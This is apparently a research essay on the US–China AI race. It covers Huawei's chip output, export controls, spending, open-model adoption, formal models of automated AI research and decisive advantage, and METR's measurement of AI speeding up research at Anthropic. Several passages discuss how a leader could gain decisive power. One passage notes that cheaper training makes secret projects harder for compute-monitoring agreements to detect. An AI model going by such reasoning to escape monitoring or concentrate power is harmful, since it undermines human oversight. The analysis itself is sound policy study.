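### How fast Huawei is progressing

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and concluded that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up.

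Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, because Huawei has to rely on older manufacturing processes. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. In the long term, Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way will not arrive until 2030.

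Huawei also has to keep up with a growing market. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China has to increase its supply that quickly just to keep its present share of new chips.

Chinese developers can already do a lot with domestic hardware. BCG notes that DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, although it trained the model at least partly on Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines several claims about domestic chips, including Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them. The Chinese government is forcing a faster switch to domestic chips. It requires state-funded data centres to use them exclusively, and it has not allowed ByteDance, Nvidia's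 largest Chinese customer, to deploy the high-end American chips that Washington now permits it to buy.

### What export controls could change

Chinese companies can use more compute than China's chip industry provides, because they also buy smuggled chips and rent computing time abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is over five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings.

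Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, includes such compute in two scenarios. Both compare the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to export the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory.

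| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | In 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two. The United States keeps at least three times as much compute as China in every case, but a threefold advantage would lead to a very different world from a seventeenfold one. Single decisions can matter a great deal. The think tank CFR estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That many H200s would equal about 37 Horingers.

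Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, quotes Chinese analysts who likewise expect demand for affordable AI to hasten the move to domestic chips. It also cites a CNBC report that the chip rules, together with measures against distillation, could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. The controls could well hurt Chinese developers for several years and then help Chinese chipmakers.

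### Spending and revenue

The differences between companies are as large as those between countries. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. OpenAI had spent even more. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only three to six months behind the frontier, depending on the test.

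Developers use compute to serve customers as well as to improve their models, and spending on service does not raise test scores. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can be six months behind in capability and still be unable to serve more than a fraction of the leader's customers. A small capability gap therefore doesn't show that the leader's extra money buys very little. Tang Jie, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

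American companies are also spending more than Chinese companies on future capacity. BCG puts capital spending by the top technology companies at over $400 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $63 billion in China, and expects the American figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. Not all of this spending goes to AI, and a dollar buys different amounts of construction in the two countries.

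Revenue helps sustain this spending. Wang observes that American developers can earn far more than Chinese ones and use the money to attract engineers, including many from China, who also come for the compute. According to BCG, the three largest American cloud providers hold contracts for more than $1.4 trillion in future revenue, more than twice as much as a year earlier. But much of the industry's money depends on other parts of the industry. BCG counts over $1.5 trillion in deals since 2024 among American AI developers, chip designers, cloud companies and investors, and warns that a default by one major company could quickly affect the rest. China's smaller spending may be easier to sustain if the boom ends.

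### What AI can earn on real projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Its score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

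The same models are much closer together on broad indexes. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's own capability index and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4. That two-point gap is about one month of progress at the rate Anthropic's best released model improved between June and November. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. A small difference on an index can therefore accompany a twofold difference in finished work.

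The size of the gap depends partly on whether one counts successes or failures. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as the other two but failed only about a quarter less often, on 59% of projects instead of 79%. A client who pays only for acceptable results would get about twice as many from Fable 5.2. The gain would be much smaller for a client who hoped to stop checking the work, because most of Fable 5.2's projects still fall short.

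The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic's AI is worth twice as much as its rivals'. Opus 5.5 is an Anthropic model too, and by 17 November OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-6 Astra. None of the three scores is for a Chinese or open-weight model, and Anthropic published them to launch its own product. Kimi K3's near tie with Fable 5 on office work also suggests that a follower can be closer to the leader on paid tasks than on general tests.

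Differences in model quality and the number of copies multiply. If one developer's model succeeds on projects twice as often as a rival's, and the developer can run ten times as many copies, it can complete twenty times as many acceptable projects in the same time, provided it can find enough customers.

### Cheap models and wide use

The figures on use are more favourable to followers. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. BCG reports that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. It also projected that China, with about 17% of the world's population, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026.

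Price explains much of this. In May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $11.25, more than six times as much. The difference per finished task can be smaller, because some models use more tokens than others. On the office-work test, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures probably overstate China's share of what AI accomplishes. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's rankings miss most of Claude's use. Token counts also don't measure how much computation each token takes. If China processes as many tokens as the United States with an eighth of the compute, and both countries devote the same share of their chips to this work, the average Chinese token uses an eighth as much computation. Many of China's tokens must then come from small models doing simple work.

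Wide use also gives a developer less power when the model is open, since the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies and earns nothing from them unless the licence requires payment. The user gains more, above all independence. BCG reports that in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. This cut off foreign companies that relied on Fable 5, but not those running weaker open models on their own machines.

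However, many users do not have their own machines. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Chinese developers can reach foreign customers without owning the chips to serve them. But the companies that own those data centres could stop hosting the models, and the US government could order them to.

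China's influence may spread more securely through its existing ties, which comparisons of models or chips don't measure. BCG finds that China is now the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South. China has also financed, built or operates over a third of Africa's commercial ports. Governments that already depend on Chinese lenders and builders may find it easiest to buy Chinese AI as well. Comparisons of models or chips also leave out China's use of robots. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which gives it more places to use AI in factories.

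### Training a leading model with less compute

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many had used considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

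A run of that size is within reach of a large Chinese site. Using the same realistic speed as before, 400 trillion operations per second for each H100-equivalent, Horinger would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000\times(4\times10^{14})}\approx 3.1\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 36\ \text{days}$$

The run would take 80 days if Horinger's size is at the low end of the range. This assumes that the whole site works on one model and that Huawei's chips are as efficient in practice as Nvidia's, so the run would probably take longer, though it would still take months rather than years.

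In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a short LessWrong discussion, two commenters took this as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute than they had thought, a secret project is easier to hide. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. Since June, it has recommended that legal thresholds based on training compute start at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the level it previously supported.

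A third commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that "most" models in the disclosure could exclude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest. He also replied that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that if Fable 5 took $3\times10^{26}$ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so a company without its techniques might need several times as much compute for the same result. The compute figure for a final training run also excludes the experiments behind it, which use most of a developer's compute.

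Cheaper training therefore strengthens the first premise more than the second. It lets more actors build a model close to the leader's, but it does not give them the chips to run as many copies as the leader can. If anything, it makes scores a worse guide to power, because a developer with one large site and a developer with twenty could end up with similar models.

### Equal power or enough power

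The second premise is doubtful as stated, but the optimistic argument may not need it. For actors to keep each other in check, each needs enough power to stop the others from imposing their will, which can be much less than equal power.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, yet its arsenal was large enough to make attacking it extremely dangerous. China still has nuclear weapons, so an American lead of six months in AI, or eight times the compute, would not by itself let the United States dictate terms to it. The United States would have to use that lead to build something that could disable China's arsenal or reliably intercept its missiles, and test scores are poor evidence of how close anyone is to doing that.

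In business, too, a weaker model is often good enough. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. The investor has money at stake, and the 5% may include the most valuable work, such as designing chips or developing drugs. But if the forecast is roughly right, the shift to open models would also weaken the leaders by cutting the revenue that pays for their compute.

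Being behind is riskier in cyber defence, because a defender has to find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does. Access to its own source code can partly make up for running fewer copies of a model, but it may not make up for having a weaker one. If the attacker's model finds flaws that the defender's cannot recognise, running more copies of the defender's model helps very little. Open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a follower could be exposed for that long after each advance. During that time, it would depend partly on the leader's restraint and partly on others fixing flaws. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, their fixes also protected people who could not use the model.

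What counts as enough also varies between countries. China has nuclear weapons, a large industrial base and its own chipmakers, so it can probably resist pressure from the United States even while well behind in AI. Most countries have none of these. Even the European Union had only 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the American total. Its members would need American or Chinese chips to run almost any model at scale. An open model close to the frontier gives them some independence from its developer, but little from their hardware suppliers.

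## What formal models say automated AI research does to a lead

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that followers will stay close while AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of that situation. Nobody has measured the inputs well enough for these models to forecast the size of a lead, but we can use them to identify which assumptions make a lead grow or shrink.

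### The feedback loop

A better AI can do more research, and the extra research produces an even better AI. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows, because two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times never add up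 to more than eight months, so the toy model reaches infinite progress by month eight. Real software would run into physical limits first.

The number of AI researchers doubles each time software does, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson use $r$ for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

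Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build the same idea into a standard growth equation. Without the constants that only set the starting speed, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=a\,R^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta},\qquad R=L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha},\qquad L\propto S$$

Here $S$ is the level of AI software, which includes algorithms, data and everything else apart from hardware. Research input $R$ combines cognitive labour $L$ with compute for experiments $C$, which Davidson and Houlden hold constant. Labour grows in proportion to $S$ because AI does all the research. A value of $\lambda$ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The other two parameters are $\beta$, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and $\alpha$, which is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. Putting the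 three parts together gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as software improves if $\lambda\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the same as $r>1$.

Progress can be fast for a while even when $r$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of software takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today. If $r$ is 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and under eight days.

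### How fast progress might become

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of $r$ from Epoch AI for several kinds of software. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. These figures come from a period when researchers had more compute each year, which may have made discoveries easier. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

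At the median, acceleration is slow. Even if parallel research and experiments imposed no penalty, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, so the pace would double only after six doublings. Most of the early speed comes from the jump when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define that point as when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They guess that software would then progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to added compute, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone would make overall AI progress four times as fast.

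They estimate about a 60% chance that the software feedback loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. The model assumes that AI has fully replaced human researchers and that nobody pauses for safety checks.

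*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before AI fully replaces human researchers. Better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the remaining human ones can delay the rest. The model leaves out the main objection to an intelligence explosion, which is that a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the acceleration.

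### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If careful thinking cannot replace experiments, a company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before will soon have researchers waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection. Epoch AI acknowledged that there was no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both researchers and chips, but noted that this kind of dependence is common elsewhere in the economy.

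The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$ (unrelated to the $\sigma$ in the scoring formulas above), measures how easily cognitive labour and compute can replace each other. When it is high, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much cognitive labour but no more compute, and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Research input multiplies by |
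|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the research input. Whether software progress alone can cause an explosion therefore depends largely on this elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, by enough that human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. Above 1, an explosion looks possible. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

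Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so if companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers are good substitutes. Their data consist of 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

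The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour depends on how compute is measured. The elasticity was 2.58 using raw compute, which means that compute and labour substitute for each other easily. It was −0.10 using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages.

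The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu applied a figure for OpenAI's 2024 split between research and training compute to every company in every year. As they point out, this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

Eth and Davidson argue that automated researchers could learn more from small experiments, and note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But human researchers already extrapolate from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this changes the conditions for an intelligence explosion only if AI becomes better at it than people are.

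A thought experiment on the Alignment Forum page for *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* is a better argument against a very low elasticity. In it, today's AI companies have the same staff, but their only compute is one person with an abacus. The same reasoning would then imply that modern chips would make AI progress only about four times as fast, which is absurd. The formula may therefore fail over very large changes in compute, and an elasticity that fits today's companies may not fit a company with millions of AI researchers, though this doesn't show that labour can replace compute. Whitfill has raised a related possibility, that the elasticity falls as labour grows, in which case progress would accelerate sharply for a while and then fade.

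The bottleneck doesn't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and a follower has the same software as the leader but a tenth of its chips, split between uses in the same proportions. The follower then has a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as much compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version, its research input is a tenth of the leader's whatever the elasticity, and its progress is slower by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$. That factor is 10 if parallel research involves no duplication ($\lambda = 1$) and about 3 if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

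### Four illustrative cases

In a simple example of how a speed-up affects a lead, one unit is the progress AI made in a month at the old pace, so a follower three months behind is three units behind. The leader then reaches a threshold at which AI does most of its research, and its pace jumps to five units a month. That is close to the fourfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden's median implies, plus a little for new chips. The other numbers are only illustrative.

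In case 1, both developers follow the same accelerating path, with the follower always three months behind. The lag never changes, but the distance in capability grows from three units to fifteen once the leader has spent three months advancing at five units a month. This result depends on the follower getting the same speed-up at the same level of capability.

Case 2 covers the transition. When the leader crosses the threshold, the follower is three units short of it and still moving at one unit a month. The distance grows by four units a month for three months, from three to fifteen, and stops growing when the follower crosses too. The final distance depends on how long the follower takes to reach the threshold. If rented AI tools helped it get there in two months, the distance would stop growing at ten units. If it lost access to the leader's models and needed six months, the distance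 would reach thirty.

Case 3 starts where case 2 ends, but the follower has fewer chips and speeds up only to two units a month. A sevenfold difference in chips would produce roughly that ratio of speeds if $\lambda$ were 0.5. The distance grows by three units a month, from 15 to 51 after a year, and the backward-looking lag grows from three months to about ten. The follower would then need more than two years to reach the position the leader holds at the end of that year.

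This result depends on the assumptions that nothing leaks from the leader to the follower and that $r$ is at least 1. At $r=1$, speeds are constant, and above 1 the distance would grow faster and faster. Below 1, the distance would eventually level off, because the leader would have already made more of the easy improvements and so would slow down more than the follower.

Case 4 adds spillovers to case 3. Suppose that publications, departing staff, distillation and theft close the distance at a rate of half per month. If $D$ is the distance, then

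$$\frac{dD}{dt}=(5-2)-0.5\,D$$

The distance stops changing when $D=(5-2)/0.5=6$ units. If the follower starts 15 units behind, it closes to about eight within three months. At six units, the follower gains two units a month from its own research and three from spillovers, which matches the leader's five and keeps it 1.2 months behind. If spillovers close only a tenth of the distance per month instead of half, the distance settles at 30 units.

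| Case | Follower's pace, in units a month | Distance, in units | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same path | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 2. Leader crosses first | 1, then 5 | 3, rising to 15 | 3 |
| 3. Fewer chips | 2 | 15, rising by 3 a month | 3, rising to about 10 after a year |
| 4. Fewer chips, with spillovers | 2, plus half the distance | 6 | 1.2 |

In case 4, a tenfold rise in both developers' own speeds would raise the distance tenfold, to 60 units, but leave the lag at 1.2 months. The distance would grow unless spillovers sped up along with research. Some might, because a follower's AI could read papers and copy methods faster than people can. Others take a fixed amount of time. For instance, a leader moving at five units a month covers 20 units while a follower waits four months for a product release.

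### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

The most detailed model of a leader and a follower is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at the research organisation RAND. Sytsma asks when an early lead in AI turns into a growing income gap between two economic blocs. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and the other bloc cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter.

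Sytsma tracks gaps in technology, in how widely each bloc uses AI, and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the core of the model reduces to two equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x+m\,z,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=n\,x-q\,z$$

Here $x$ is the technology gap and $z$ is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Copying closes the technology gap at rate $k$, and the follower closes the gap in use at rate $q$. The other two terms favour the leader, because wider use generates experience that improves the technology ($m$) and better technology encourages wider use ($n$). The gaps grow without limit if $mn>kq$. With $k$ and $q$ both at 0.2, they close if $m$ and $n$ are 0.1 and grow if $m$ and $n$ are 0.3.

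A leader can also pull ahead if its technology lead directly speeds up its own research, which makes $k$ negative. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also pull ahead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, which lets it use AI more widely and improve its technology through that use. The shortage then protects the leader because the poorer bloc cannot afford to catch up.

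Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start of three months to two years. The gap closed in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of those cases. Of the other 82, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from wider use alone. Sytsma's newsletter summary of the work, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years.

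Sytsma drew the feedback of technology on itself ($-k$ in the equations above) evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations were set up to have an intelligence explosion. About 78% of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. A different range would have changed the overall 50% figure, so it should not be read as the probability that a hundredfold gap will occur. The simulations are more useful as evidence that, without self-reinforcing research, a short head start rarely becomes an extreme one.

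The top of that range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automation would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. This yields about 0.5 a year. A constant speed advantage would add that amount to the gap each year, as in case 3, but Sytsma uses it as a compound growth rate. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

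Some of the model's other simplifications favor a larger lead, and others a smaller one. The model has only two blocs, so third countries cannot help the follower or form alliances. Its parameters never change, although Sytsma notes that if copying intensified as the gap widened, a gap that would otherwise grow forever would stay finite, though large. In the model, AI can do any human job and never escapes its owners' control. Even if AI could not do every job, one bloc could still gain a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma says explicitly that the model is about income, not military power.

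Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower's response works much better when the leader's advantage doesn't come from an intelligence explosion. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the follower could respond with measures that slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped, but the measures still worked only about a quarter of the time against an intelligence explosion.

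### Arguments over whether the gap will grow

Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's warning that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI helps make smarter AI. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the central forecast of *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researchers and others, fits about six years of progress into eight months, or nine months of progress per month. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth 27 months of progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster.

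This supports the claim that a short lead can become a large advantage in capability, but not that the advantage will last. If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, as in case 1, the advantage disappears once the technology reaches its limits, because the leader stops improving and the follower catches up. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use its advantage before then, or have something the follower can't get, most plausibly chips.

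People who expect knowledge to spread quickly doubt that such a lead can last. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued in 2023 that researchers who change employers, spies and open-source developers would make any advantage in algorithms "fleeting at best". They quoted Amodei's admission that a state that made stealing Anthropic's model weights its top priority would succeed. Theft can close a capability gap at once, but in case 3 the gap would start growing again at three units a month because the leader still has more chips. A follower that stole the leader's model every four months would be six units behind on average, the same as in case 4.

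Their forecast about hardware has held up worse. They thought China might be a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's, but Huawei is still far behind in 2026. Past leads in algorithms also come from a period when people did most of the research and spent months turning an idea into a product. Diffusion kept up with that rate of progress, but it might not if automated research made progress five times faster.

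Others expect physical production to slow the leader down. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish explosions in which AI improves only software, both software and chip technology, or the "full stack", which also includes chip production. They think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across the many countries and industries that take part in production.

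How much protection this gives depends on how soon the software loop ends. Davidson and Houlden cite the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that the loop would improve algorithms more than tenfold. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a tenfold improvement equals about one year of overall AI progress, or 12 units. At five units a month, the leader would make this progress in under two and a half months and then return to the old pace. A follower three months behind would fall almost 13 units behind, then go through the same burst and be three units behind again about five and a half months after the leader's burst began. Davidson and Houlden expect 6 to 16 tenfold improvements before software reaches its limits, which would leave room for a much longer period of fast progress.

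Training time could also slow the leader. The most powerful models take months to train, and an AI researcher's ideas may not help until the next model is ready. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if efficiency rose 30-fold, a developer could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.

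If a chip shortage slows AI research, the slowdown helps followers only if they can get chips too. The developer that receives most of the new chips can pull further ahead during the slowdown, and American companies currently have far more chips than Chinese ones. Because physical production takes time, other governments would have a chance to respond by copying, regulating, negotiating or threatening, but this wouldn't by itself give them an equal position.

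### What decides Bostrom's test

Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. The four cases suggest splitting that comparison into several quantities. The first two are how long after the leader the follower reaches the threshold, and how fast the leader moves once it has crossed. Their product is the distance between them when the follower crosses. How that distance then changes depends on $r$, on how much of the leader's speed the follower can match with its own chips, and on the rate of spillovers. The last quantity is how large a distance would be decisive.

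Suppose a leader needed an advantage of 36 units, or three years of progress at the old pace, to dominate the rest of the world. With a three-month lead and a follower on the same path, it would need a pace of 12 units a month to reach that advantage. A leader with more chips, as in case 3, could move at only five units a month and still reach it ten months after crossing the threshold. With the spillovers of case 4, the leader would reach it only if it outpaced the follower's own research by 18 units a month instead of three.

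The leader would also have to stay that far ahead for long enough to use its advantage. A superintelligent AI might design a defence against nuclear missiles in a week, but building and deploying it would take factories, materials and time, and other states could see what was happening in the meantime. This could take longer than a lead of a few months, however much progress separated the leader from its rivals.

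## What measurements inside companies show about faster AI research

Applying the growth models to a real race requires knowing how much AI already speeds up AI research. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond what the leading companies told them. Since then, METR has examined Anthropic from the inside, and OpenAI has published figures that METR could use for a second estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

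The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

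METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain of its overall estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

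*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were handled, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that the figure fell because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look too steep, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The 1.4 estimate may be more useful for comparing leaders with followers because it isn't based on a single company.

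METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time it used to need for one, AI is responsible for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and everything else, including better data and people's own ideas, for the other 0.2. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

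Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's public finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year is therefore hard to check.

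### A faster trend or a single jump

Claude Opus 4.7's score is evidence against a general speed-up. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, nine days after Claude Mythos Preview. The company had drawn a straight line through the scores of its best earlier models on its index, and that line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, but Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic also interviewed the people who worked on Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance. Mythos Preview might therefore have been a single jump, perhaps because it was a larger model.

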